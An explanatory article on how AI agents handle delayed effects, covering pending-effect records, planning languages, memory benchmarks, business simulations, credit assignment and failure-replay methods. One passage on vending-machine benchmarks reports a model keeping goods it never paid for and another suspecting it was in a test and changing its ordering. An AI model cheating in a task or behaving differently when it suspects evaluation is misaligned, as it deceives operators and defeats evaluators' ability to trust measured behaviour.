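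This larger state has the Markov property again because it includes everything still pending. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) uses the same construction for an agent that sees the world a fixed number of steps late. The best policy for the enlarged problem is also the best for the original one, so ordinary learning algorithms can work on it. In the shop, the agent sees the shelf immediately but its order takes effect late. According to *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), observation delays and action delays are equivalent and add up. If the shelf count also reached the agent two days late, it would need its last seven actions.

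The enlarged state quickly becomes unwieldy. With ten possible actions and a delay of five, each observed state splits into $10^5 = 100{,}000$ combinations. A program that learns a separate value for each combination would need an enormous amount of experience. A list of pending effects holds the same information in only five entries at a time, and the agent can work out what each entry will do instead of learning every combination separately. For most agents the list would be even shorter, because actions such as checking a price or reading an email leave nothing pending.

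A list also works when delays vary. If the supplier postpones the delivery to day 9, the order drops out of the last five actions on day 6, before the goods arrive. An entry for the order in a list can stay until they do.

The agent can use the list to calculate what is coming. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) describes the most common approach to delays as learning a model of the environment and using it to simulate the queued actions from the last observed state. On day 2, the shop's agent can do this by arithmetic. It starts with 45 units, subtracts three days' sales at 15 a day, and adds the 100 units due to arrive, which gives 100 on the morning of day 5.

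A delay can hurt an agent's performance even when the agent knows all of its pending actions. *At Human Speed* (2018) trained game-playing programs on six Atari games with delays of up to five steps, and gave each program the full queue of its pending actions. Scores still fell clearly in five games as the delay grew, while results in Ms. Pacman were mixed. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since even a perfect player can't respond in time to something unexpected.

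### The beer game

People also order too much when deliveries are slow. In the beer game, a classic management exercise, each player runs one stage of a supply chain and orders stock that arrives only after a delay. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, which appeared as a journal article in 1989, fitted the players' decisions with a rule of roughly this form:

$$\text{order} = \text{expected sales} + \alpha\,(\text{target} - \text{stock} - \beta \cdot \text{pending orders}).$$

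Here $\alpha$ is how strongly the player corrects a shortfall, and $\beta$ is the weight given to orders already placed. A player who counted those orders in full would have $\beta = 1$. Sterman's estimates of $\beta$ averaged about a third.

The shop agent can still over-order if it counts pending stock only partially. If it counted only a third of the pending 100 units, it would calculate a stock of about 78 units on day 2, 63 on day 3 and 48 on day 4, so it would place one unnecessary order instead of three.

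Uncertainty about customer demand doesn't fully explain the players' behavior. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player the distribution of demand and removed the usual operational causes of unstable ordering from the game. The bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more widely the further a stage is from the customer, still appeared.

### What a pending-effect record should contain

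The causal links recommended earlier connect the delivery to the advert and the helper, but they don't include a date or a way to tell that the goods have arrived. A record of a pending effect needs six fields.

| Field | Entry for the shop's order |
|---|---|
| Cause | Order placed on day 0, with its order number |
| Expected effect | 100 more units in stock |
| Due time or trigger | Morning of day 5 |
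| Uncertainty | One delivery in five comes two days late |
| How to check arrival | Match the delivery note to the order number and count the units |
| What to do if it fails to arrive | At noon on day 5, ask the supplier for a new date, then review the advert and the helper |

Some effects follow another event rather than a set date. For example, a supplier may refund damaged goods only after receiving them back, so the agent should start expecting the money once the goods reach the supplier.

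The uncertainty field lets the agent decide how much spare stock to hold. The shelf is empty by the morning of day 5, so a delivery two days late means 30 lost sales. With a one-in-five chance of that delay, the expected loss is six sales, which the agent can weigh against the cost of keeping more units.

The last two fields matter because an entry that stays open too long can be worse than no entry. Suppose the goods arrive on day 5 but the agent never closes the entry. It keeps adding 100 units to its count as if they were still on the way, so the total never falls below 50. The shelf empties on day 11, and the agent never orders again. The same thing happens if the supplier loses the order and nobody checks. If only 60 units arrive, the entry should stay open for the other 40. If the supplier cancels the order, the entry also closes, but the agent then has to revise everything that relied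 on it.

In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a similar record of what an agent intends to do. Each entry in their system, PRO-MEMORY, contains an identifier, a goal, an optional condition for acting, a flag for whether the intention recurs, and references to the observations behind it. The system also distinguishes among pending intentions, those ready to act on, and those whose action the agent has issued. Issuing an action, such as the shop's order, doesn't show that it achieved its purpose.

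### Timed effects in planning languages

Planning researchers had to write delayed effects in a form that software could reason about. Their standard notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which grew out of STRIPS. In PDDL 2.1, which Maria Fox and Derek Long published in 2003, an action can have a duration, with separate effects at its start and end:

```
(:durative-action order-goods
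  :parameters ()
  :duration (= ?duration 5)
  :condition (at start (have-money))
  :effect (and (at start (not (have-money)))
               (at end (increase (stock) 100))))
```

The payment goes out immediately, and the stock arrives five days later. A condition can also apply "over all", meaning for the whole duration. If the supplier delivers only to customers with an open account, the account must stay open from day 0 to day 5, so the planner rejects any plan that closes it on day 3.

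This format treats the delivery as the end of the agent's own action. PDDL+, a later extension by the same researchers, separates what the agent chooses from what the world then does. An *action* is a choice. A *process* changes quantities continuously for as long as its condition holds, and an *event* happens as soon as its condition becomes true, whether or not the agent wants it. The order then only puts the goods in transit and sets a counter to zero, and two further rules cover the rest:

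```
(:process transit
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (in-transit)
  :effect (increase (days-out) (* #t 1)))

(:event delivery
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (in-transit) (>= (days-out) 5))
  :effect (and (not (in-transit))
               (increase (stock) 100)))
```

The symbol `#t` stands for elapsed time, so the counter rises by one each day. PDDL+ suits the shop better because the agent can't stop the goods from arriving by leaving the delivery out of its plan. The steady sale of 15 units a day would be another process.

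An agent that makes a new plan on day 2 has to account for an order it has already placed. PDDL 2.2 can represent the delivery as a timed initial literal, a fact that will become true at a stated time whatever the agent does. The entry `(at 3 (goods-delivered))` means that the goods will be there three days from now. An agent could keep its pending effects as a list and have ordinary software translate the list into the planner's format each time it replans. The translation would lose the uncertainty field, because these versions of PDDL have no probabilities. The planner would treat delivery on day 5 as certain, so the agent would have to run the planner again with a later date to check whether the plan still works if the delivery is late.

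### Remembering to act later

The pending-effect record combines a prediction that 100 units will arrive on day 5 with an intention to check for them that day. An agent can get either one right without the other. It might set a reminder to check the delivery on day 5 and still place a duplicate order on day 2, because the reminder doesn't change how it counts stock. Or it might count the 100 units correctly all week but forget to check that they arrived.

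In psychology, prospective memory means remembering to carry out an intention at the right moment. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests it in LLM agents with a simulated week of 80 steps and 81 scored tasks. At each step, the agent reads a short scene, picks one of three everyday activities to move on, and may carry out tasks from a menu. Some tasks are due at a set time, while others, such as taking an antibiotic at breakfast, are due when something happens. The menu also includes tasks for later and, over the course of the week, 74 decoys. The agent must check the clock, email and nine other information channels itself, and 15 tasks depend on information from a channel other than the clock. Seven tasks carry over from an earlier day, and 11 messages cancel, replace or reschedule something.

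Liu and Gabriel ran eight models in eight configurations. F1 falls with every due task an agent misses and every action it takes that wasn't due. The table gives the total number of those wrong actions across all eight models.

| Configuration | Average F1 (%) | Wrong actions | Tasks from an earlier day done on time (%) | Changed tasks done on time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 60.0 | 199 | 44.6 | 37.5 |
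| Agent that keeps a to-do list | 62.8 | 134 | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| Agent that can switch on regular prompts to check channels | 65.1 | 178 | 50.0 | 44.4 |
| Automatic prompts every 60 minutes | 56.6 | 422 | 32.1 | 44.4 |
| Automatic prompts every 30 minutes | 57.8 | 489 | 35.7 | 47.2 |
| Three specialist agents and a coordinator | 45.2 | 273 | 10.7 | 20.8 |
| The specialists, by majority vote | 37.2 | 655 | 17.9 | 38.9 |
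| The specialists, by unanimous vote | 35.3 | 279 | 16.1 | 23.6 |

GPT-5.4 scored 79.1 percent in the best configuration, the highest score in the study. The abstract gives its score as 65.1 percent, but that is the average of all eight models in that configuration. GPT-5.3-Codex and Mistral Large did best with no aid, while the small Qwen3-8B rose from 42.0 to 71.9 percent when it could switch on the prompts. Each score comes from one run of the same week, so small differences between configurations mean little.

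Frequent reminders led agents to do more tasks on time but also to do many things that weren't due. The worst errors involved information the agent had to look up. With optional prompts, agents completed 55 percent of the tasks that required checking the clock but only 10 percent of those that required checking another channel. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never checked the library's channel for a notice about a reserved book. Checking more often doesn't solve the problem by itself. The three specialists together made 1,661 queries across the eight models and still completed only 5 percent of the tasks that depended on a channel other than the clock. A pending-effect record could help by listing which channel to check and on what day.

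Agents also dropped a less obvious task when another was due at the same step. In one case, an errand had moved to 11:00, when a routine dose of medicine was also due. Qwen3-32B checked the clock and took only the medicine.

Agents with the to-do list took a third fewer wrong actions than agents without it, but they completed fewer of the tasks from an earlier day. The difference was four tasks out of 56 and may be due to chance, but the list's format can't have helped. The list held at most five items, and agents had to keep the most urgent ones, which favors today's tasks over later ones. Agents also had to identify each task by its menu label, such as "task_7", and the benchmark reshuffles those labels every day, so a list made on Monday could point to the wrong action on Tuesday. Records need identifiers that stay valid until the delayed effect arrives, such as the supplier's order number.

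PRO-MEMORY raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the same week from 52.2 to 76.0 percent. In that run the system also received the evaluator's feedback after each simulated day, so the gain is hard to attribute to the records. GPT-4o was tested without the feedback, which makes its results a fairer comparison. It scored 47.8 percent with no memory system, 69.1 percent with the best rival system and 70.1 percent with PRO-MEMORY.

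Bei and colleagues then switched off parts of their system. When it discarded its pending intentions at every new event, Sonnet's score fell by only 2.2 points, perhaps because the acting model still had its own context to rely on. When the system read the latest observations instead of those linked to each intention, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 8.5 points. The links from each intention to the original request seem to have mattered more than the list of intentions. In one example, two rival memory systems proposed a planned call to an insurance desk too early because they retrieved the plan when something related came up.

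None of these scores measures prediction, because the clock or outside news triggers every task in PM-Bench and the agent never has to work out the later effects of its own actions.

### A simulated year in business

Long business simulations require both abilities, because stock takes days to arrive and customers keep buying in the meantime. The first well-known one, *Vending-Bench* (2025) by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, gave an agent one vending machine to run. Even the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had runs that collapsed, typically after the agent misread its situation, for example by believing an order had arrived before it had. The agent then went off on tangents or gave up. Models generally stalled well after their memory was full, so filling the context window was not the cause. These failures are direct evidence that the agents tracked pending effects poorly, but the models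 are now nearly two years old.

Current models do far better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and tools for notes and reminders, and runs a vending machine for a year in which deliveries can be late and trusted suppliers can close. GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 ranking with an average final balance of $15,515. An agent that often lost track of its orders would probably struggle to earn that much, though the balance doesn't measure how often the model placed duplicate orders or ran out of stock.

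The balance also depends on other factors. Andon Labs found that the best models kept using their tools steadily all year and bought at good prices. Some models also gained by cheating. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that the model remembered the benchmark's paper, suspected that events were part of a test, and placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. This low score is not evidence that the model forgot its deliveries.

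*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares five models with a simple program whose fixed rules count outstanding orders and allow for the delivery time. Each agent starts with 40,000 yuan and runs 20 vending machines for 180 days, and orders take about three days to reach a shared warehouse. The program finished with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with 309,000, and the other four models finished with between 92,000 and 148,000.

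The daily report lists stock in transit, so the agents didn't have to remember their pending orders. The program also chose better products than any of those four models, so we can't conclude that the models ignored their pending orders. One of Kimi K3's failures does involve a delay. On day 170 it tried to restock seven sites while an order was still on its way, and the software rejected all 49 transfers because the warehouse didn't have enough of the requested products. Shi and colleagues present this as an illustration and don't measure how often it happens.

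*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts more strain on memory. Each of 18 models runs up to four online shops for a simulated year. Once the agent's context passes 120,000 tokens, the software deletes the oldest exchanges, and only the agent's own notes, at most 20, are safe from deletion. Goods arrive some time after they are ordered, so an agent can forget an order it placed before a deletion. GPT-5.6 Sol turned 100,000 yuan into 1.43 million on average, so deletions don't rule out good results. But the total also depends on bargaining, avoiding fraud and choosing what to sell, so it doesn't show how well the agent tracked its orders.

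A more direct test would run the same shop with delivery times of one, five and ten days, once with goods in transit on the daily report and once without. The researchers would count duplicate orders and days with empty shelves, and would ask the agent each morning how much stock it expects on each of the next ten days. Duplicates that appear only when the report leaves out the goods in transit would point to a memory problem, which a pending-effect record could fix. If the agent orders twice even when the goods are listed, it is failing to use information it has, and ordinary software should add up the stock and pass it the total.

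## Tracing a late outcome to the step that caused it

On day 6 the shop's advert brings in 70 customers, but the goods are late and everyone leaves with nothing. The agent's log contains every step of the week, but that may not be enough to identify which step to change next time. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier steps deserve credit or blame for an outcome. It gets harder in long tasks because a single pass or fail at the end becomes less informative as the number of steps grows, as Chen and colleagues conclude in their survey of such tasks.

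### Remembering a step without crediting it

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni et al., 2023) measures memory and credit assignment separately. A task's memory length is how far back an agent must look to choose its next action well. Its credit-assignment length is the number of steps that must pass before the best action has produced more total reward than any worse one.

Suppose the shop's order costs $300 on day 0 and brings in an extra $75 a day from day 5. On day 4, the agent only has to look back four days to know that goods are coming. But the order doesn't turn a profit until day 9, so the credit-assignment length is ten days.

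Ni and colleagues built two mazes that differ only in the position of a sign. In both, an agent walks down a long corridor and turns left or right at the end, where only one side has a reward. The sign shows which side is correct. In the passive maze, the agent sees the sign at the start, and any step that isn't forward brings an immediate penalty, so the only difficulty is remembering the sign. In the active maze, the sign is one step behind the start, so the agent has to step back to read it, and the benefit of that step comes only at the end.

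Small transformers, the kind of network used in LLMs, learned the passive maze even when they had to remember the sign for 1,500 steps, but they failed the active maze at 250 steps. This shows that a good memory isn't enough to trace an outcome to its cause. The experiment doesn't show how far a current LLM can trace an outcome, because these networks learned by trial and error from scratch, whereas an LLM has already learned that signs are worth reading.

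### Why delay weakens the learning signal

Reinforcement learning usually credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, counting later ones for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99 per step, a reward 500 steps away is reduced to about 0.7 percent of its value ($0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$). A $600 profit therefore adds only about $4 to the credit of the order that made it possible 500 steps earlier, while a pointless action five steps before the profit gets about $571.

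Setting $\gamma$ to 1 removes the discount, but the order then also gets credit for every unrelated sale in between. *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) describes a task in which an agent has to pick up a key, spend a long time collecting apples, and then open a door with the key. The useful signal about the key shrinks in inverse proportion to the variance of the apple rewards. When that variance is high, the agent has to average over many more attempts to compensate.

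### Two earlier repairs

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, move the reward to the step that changed the expected result. They train a network on completed runs to predict the final total after every step. Each step then receives the change in the prediction:

$$r'_t = \hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}.$$

Suppose the network predicts a profit of $100 at the start of the week, $400 after the order, still $400 after the price change, and $600 after the advert. The order receives $300 of credit, the price change none, and the advert $200. These credits and the initial $100 add up to the actual profit of $600.

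Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that moving rewards within a run leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as every run keeps its total reward and rewards aren't discounted. A poor redistribution can still slow learning. The method also needs many completed runs, and the network can fail to learn which actions produced the shop's profit. This can happen if the last observation includes the shop's bank balance, because the network can read the profit directly from it.

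Hung and colleagues' own repair, called temporal value transport, uses the agent's memory instead. When the agent strongly recalls an earlier moment $t_1$ at a later time $t_3$, the algorithm adds part of the value it now expects to the reward at $t_1$:

$$r'_{t_1} = r_{t_1} + \alpha \hat V_{t_3}.$$

Here $\hat V$ is the agent's prediction of future reward, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to carry back to the earlier step. At the door, the agent recalls the key in order to predict whether it will get in, and that recall sends credit to the moment it picked up the key. Of the agents tested, only the one with value transport learned to pick up the key reliably.

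A recalled step is not always a cause of the outcome, though. On one task that needed no long-range credit assignment, the method seems to have assigned some reward to irrelevant recalled steps, and the agent did slightly worse with the method than without it.

### Letting a language model explain the outcome

Both repairs have to learn from experience which steps matter. An LLM already knows that shops need stock and that pickaxes break stone. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, use this knowledge in a method called Explanatory World Models. They give Claude Sonnet 4.5 the log of a run and ask which earlier events explain each outcome, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each event. It may cite only events that are in the log. Ordinary software then moves the reward along these links. If an amount $m$ reaches an outcome, each cited event $c$ receives

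$$m_c = m\,\frac{w_c}{\sum_{c'} w_{c'}}.$$

Suppose the model attributes the shop's $600 profit to the delivery (weight 0.6), the advert (0.3) and the price (0.05). The software drops weights below a threshold, here 0.1, and splits the profit between the remaining causes in proportion to their weights, so the delivery gets $400 and the advert gets $200. It can then repeat the process for the causes of each step. The order explains the delivery, so the $400 moves to the order, and the total remains $600.

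In one game of Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, an agent earned 4 points for collecting wood, making a sword and collecting stone. With one level of explanation, those three achievements get the credit. With a second level, credit also goes to the table and the pickaxe that made later achievements possible. But a step that has its own explanation passes on all its credit, so if the order also explained the advert, the advert would keep none.

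The links describe how events are related and don't depend on how much each event is worth. If the shop's owner decides to value satisfied customers over profit, the software can distribute the new reward along the same links without calling the model again.

Corcoll and colleagues also tried prompts based on three ideas of what makes an explanation good:

- **Joseph Halpern's actual causation.** An event belongs in the explanation if removing or weakening it would make the outcome less expected.
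- **Tania Lombrozo's explanatory virtues.** A good explanation is simple and uses few underlying patterns, or is broad and also covers other cases.
- **David Deutsch's "hard to vary" criterion.** An explanation should depend on the details of this particular case, so that changing them would spoil it.

They compared these prompts only on KuaiRand, a dataset of short-video viewing, where they used the credit to weight a small model's training examples. Lombrozo's breadth prompt was best at separating videos people engaged with from those they skipped, scoring two points higher than equal weights. LaRe, an earlier method that uses an LLM to help predict rewards, was best at ranking videos. These results don't show which kind of explanation is most often true, or which would suit an agent that has to act.

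### How the gains change with delay

In Crafter, Corcoll and colleagues withheld all rewards until the end of the game and varied the game's maximum length. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, stayed close to random play at every length. Explanatory World Models scored only a little above LaRe at 150 steps, but about twice as high as LaRe at 1,000 steps.

WordCraft is a puzzle in which an agent combines items, such as water and earth, to make new ones. When the target item took two combinations to make, every method solved the puzzle. When it took three, LaRe barely learned and PPO did little better than random, while Explanatory World Models came close to a version that was given the true recipes.

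The advantage clearly grew with delay, but both games follow rules that an LLM can largely guess. On KuaiRand, where the explainer received videos mainly as anonymous numbers, the method did worse than rewarding each step directly. Hiding the titles in a movie dataset also lowered its score. Corcoll and colleagues didn't run Crafter with meaningless names, so we can't tell how much of the gain there came from reading the log and how much from the LLM's prior knowledge of the game. The shop's agent would also benefit from general knowledge, but an agent working with an unfamiliar machine might not.

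### Naming the decisive step in one failed run

These methods improve a policy over many runs, but an agent that has just failed once needs to know which step caused that failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures of multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling them and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels.

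The usual way to get such a verdict is to ask an LLM. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), for example, prompts the model for the single critical step and a rationale of one to three sentences, with instructions to choose the step that introduced an error over later ones that only repeated it.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the agent and step responsible for an outcome by reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly narrowing it down by half. With the whole log, GPT-4o named the correct agent 53.5 percent of the time. Reading one step at a time worked best for finding the exact step, but it was right only 14.2 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for random guessing. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy was near zero with all three methods.

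Dependencies between steps help trace a late outcome to its cause. *DeFA*, by Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), first has a model link each step to the earlier results it used. It then looks for suspicious steps, follows their effects through the links, and prompts the model to choose among the suspicious steps. In one log, a web-browsing agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, a second agent had the information it needed but overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing two lists, which led to a wrong count at step 19. Following the links back from the wrong count leads to step 16.

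The table shows how often each method found the exact step, with all methods using the same model, GLM-5.2. Who&When Pro is a newer and larger dataset.

| Method | Who&When (%) | Who&When Pro, text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17.9 | 69.7 |
| One step at a time | 27.2 | 69.0 |
| Narrowing down by halves | 31.5 | 64.3 |
| Best rival system | 43.5 | 72.0 |
| DeFA | 52.7 | 80.3 |

When Deng and colleagues removed the links between errors and their effects but kept the same candidate steps, accuracy fell. This is fairly direct evidence that the links help a model diagnose failures.

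The high scores on Who&When Pro should be read with caution. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators made each failure by inserting one error into a successful run, and kept only the runs that then failed. This makes the labels trustworthy, but the insertion can leave traces that give away the error's location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the dataset, choosing the last step that contains any reasoning finds the error 99.7 percent of the time. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a similar rule on another benchmark, where agents mostly fail by leaving something out. Always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time on three sets of runs, and beat every trained method. Accuracy figures are therefore hard to interpret without a comparison to such simple rules.

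### Replaying the run with one step changed

The definition of a decisive error describes an experiment, and sometimes an agent can run it. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do so in a simulated online retailer's back office. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the exact situation before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. It also replays the original action five times from the same point, as a placebo, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try anyway. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

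$$\hat\rho(t, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t).$$

$Y_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The placebo matters a great deal because when Canale and Soulis replayed the original action at random steps, the agent succeeded 28 percent of the time without any correction.

Thirteen models were tested on 62 failed runs averaging 66 steps. Grok 4.7 scored highest, raising the success rate by 51 points, but the differences between models were too small to establish a ranking. In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded four or five times out of five, compared with once for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42, and the agent then failed all five times, whereas it succeeded three times out of five with its original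 refund.

Here is the same kind of replay for the shop, with invented results. On day 0 the agent places its order, sets the price, and books the advert and the helper for day 6. On day 3 the supplier writes that the goods will arrive on day 9. The agent files the message and changes nothing. Success means selling at least 50 units to the advert's customers.

1. **Restore.** Return a simulated copy of the shop to day 3, just before the agent files the message, with the same log, bookings and pending order.
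2. **Change one action.** Move the advert to day 10 instead of filing the message.
3. **Continue.** Let the same agent run the shop from there, ten times.
4. **Run the placebo.** Go back to the same point, file the message as before, and continue ten times.
5. **Compare.** Subtract the placebo's success rate, then do the same for the other suspected steps.

| Original step | Replacement | Successes with replacement | Successes with original | Difference |
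|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the price, day 0 | Set it 10 percent lower | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 points |
| Book the advert for day 6, day 0 | Book it for day 12 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | +80 points |
| File the supplier's message, day 3 | Move the advert to day 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | +80 points |

The original actions succeed in one run, because the agent happens to notice the clash on day 5. The day-3 replacement fails in one run, because the agent forgets to move the helper and can serve only 30 customers.

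The price made no difference, but two changes repair the run equally well. Choosing the earlier one would blame the booking on day 0, when the agent had no reason to expect a delay. *TRAJDEBUG*'s prompt includes a sensible rule to prefer the first step where the agent had enough information to act correctly, which here is day 3. The choice matters because it affects what lesson the agent learns. Always booking adverts for day 12 would lose time whenever the supplier is punctual, whereas checking the advert when a delivery date changes takes almost no effort.

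### When steps matter only together

Changing one step at a time can count the same success twice. In the earlier structural model of the shop, an on-time delivery leads to 10 sales with neither the advert nor the helper, 30 with only the advert, 10 with only the helper and 70 with both. Starting with both, removing only the advert reduces sales by 60, and removing only the helper reduces them by 40. These reductions total 100, although the advert and helper together added only 60 sales.

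*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such cases with Shapley values, which average what each step adds across every order in which the steps could be added. The advert adds 20 sales if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so it gets 40. The helper adds 0 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so it gets 20. The credits now sum to 60, the total number of sales. With 20 steps there are more than a million combinations of steps, so a program has to sample them.

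### How far to trust a replay

The reliability of a replay depends on how accurately the original situation is restored. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. The copies matched the originals on every check, but their continuations differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time and in 20 cases when they failed 20 percent of the time. The copies had not saved the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference.

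The copies all matched one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. The final grades in this experiment also never changed, and nobody has measured how much such differences affect a real agent. Still, replaying one unchanged run and comparing it with the original is worthwhile before trusting any conclusion about which step caused an outcome.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also describe replays that change only what the agent sees. For example, a replay of day 5 could put the supplier's message back at the top of the agent's prompt and leave the late delivery as it is. If the agent now moves the advert, it had lost track of the message. If it still does nothing, better memory won't help.

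The shop's replay also depends on how well the simulated customers match the real ones, and a mistake in the simulation would carry over into the conclusion about which step caused the outcome.

### A fluent explanation can be false

An LLM can convincingly argue that almost any step caused a failure, and the wording gives little sign of whether the argument is right. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna to diagnose the same failures again, it chose the same step only 74 percent of the time. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that a diagnosis is correct. Of all the models, GPT-6 Astra most often chose the same step as the majority of the others, but it ranked eighth at repairing the failures.

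Explanatory World Models requires explanations to cite only events from the log, but an explanation can still claim a false causal link between real events. Keeping the total reward constant prevents extra reward, though some may still go to the wrong step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that misplaced reward doesn't change which policy is best if there is no discount, so a false explanation mainly wastes training time. Memory lacks this protection, because an agent that stores "low prices cause empty shelves" and follows it acts directly on the false explanation.

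Replay is the best protection where it is possible. Where it isn't, the agent can compare runs. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes ContextEvo, a system that treats each diagnosis as a hypothesis and keeps it only if the evidence distinguishes failed runs from successful ones. For example, if the agent also filed such messages in weeks that went well, filing alone can't explain the failure. A hidden common cause can still make this comparison misleading, so it deserves less confidence than a replay.

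### Storing the verdict

The agent should store the verdict as a dependency, with enough evidence for a later check. ContextEvo keeps supporting observations, replay results and counterexamples with each hypothesis. For the shop, a record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dependency | The advert's date depends on the delivery date, because the advert needs 100 units in stock |
| Lesson | When a delivery date changes, check every advert that needs those goods |
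| Outcome explained | 70 customers left with nothing on day 6 |
| Evidence in the log | Supplier's message on day 3, advert booking, stock count on day 6 |
| Replay | 9 of 10 successes after moving the advert, 1 of 10 without; customers simulated |
| Alternatives tested | Lower price, no difference |
| Counterexamples | None so far |
| Status | Tested on one run |

The status field keeps the agent from treating one run as a general rule. The replay shows that moving the advert would have helped that week, but not that it always will. A diagnosis that nobody has replayed should have the status "untested", and the agent should revise or delete it when counterexamples appear.

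Even imperfect verdicts can be useful. Deng and colleagues passed DeFA's diagnoses, which no one had checked by replay, to a system that writes reusable instructions for agents, and accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 points. Corcoll and colleagues used their explainer to infer why simulated viewers left a video service. It produced a rule against repeating any topic from the last five videos, and following it raised the average reward from 3.8 to 6.7. A filter based on the true condition reached 15.7, so an agent that stored the rule and never tested it further would have missed most of the possible gain.

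## Updating or undoing everything that rests on a changed fact

A lesson such as "when a delivery date changes, check every advert that needs those goods" covers only adverts. One change can undermine many other items in an agent's memory, and the agent has to find all of them without changing the rest.

Suppose the shop's supplier cancels the order on day 3 and promises a refund. The message directly contradicts only one item in the agent's memory, the delivery due on day 5. It doesn't mention the storage, the advert, the helper or the price.

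| Stored item | Reason for it | After the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units will arrive on day 5 | The supplier accepted the order | False |
| The shop needs extra storage from day 5 | 100 units will arrive | Loses its reason |
| The advert on day 6 is worth running | The shop will have 100 units in stock | Loses its reason |
| The shop needs a helper on day 6 | The advert will bring in customers | Loses its reason |
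| The current price is right | Competitors charge about the same | Stands |
| The agent placed an order on day 0 | Order confirmation | Stands, as history |

The bookings still exist, and the shop owes rent on the storage even if it has nothing to store. The agent therefore has to correct its notes and then deal with the bookings.

### Beliefs that keep their reasons

Truth maintenance is the classic way to correct the notes. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, describes a program that records justifications for its beliefs and uses them to update those beliefs when an assumption fails or new information arrives. In Doyle's fuller account, *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), a typical justification $j$ has two lists: beliefs that the program must hold, $I_j$, and beliefs that it must not hold, $O_j$. The program calls a belief "in" if it currently holds it and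 "out" if it doesn't:

$$b \text{ is in} \iff \text{for some justification } j \text{ of } b,\ \text{all of } I_j \text{ are in and all of } O_j \text{ are out}.$$

The belief that 100 units will arrive might have "the supplier accepted the order" on its first list and "the supplier has canceled" on its second. When the cancellation comes in, this justification fails and the belief goes out. The beliefs about the storage and the advert lose their only justifications, and the belief about the helper follows. The belief about the price has a separate justification, so the program doesn't have to recheck it.

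A belief with two justifications survives the loss of one. If a neighbor has already given the shop 100 units, the advert is still worth running without the delivery. The program must also reject circular support. Suppose the agent noted that the advert makes sense because a helper will serve the customers, and that the helper makes sense because the advert will bring them in. These notes would still support each other after the agent stopped expecting the delivery, so Doyle's program requires every chain of reasons to start from something outside the circle.

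Beliefs that go out stay in storage with their justifications. If the supplier calls an hour later to say it canceled the wrong order, the agent retracts the cancellation and all four beliefs come back in.

The same records help a program undo its own bad choices. Ordinary backtracking undoes the most recent choice first. Suppose the agent picks a supplier, then one of three storage units, then one of ten prices, and then finds that the supplier can't deliver before the advert runs. Ordinary backtracking would try all 30 combinations of storage and price before reconsidering the supplier. Dependency-directed backtracking follows the contradiction's justifications back to the choices behind it, so the agent changes the supplier or the advert's date immediately. Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman introduced the method in 1977 in a program that analyzed electronic circuits by guessing the operating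 state of each transistor. When a combination of guesses led to a contradiction, the program recorded it and never tried it again.

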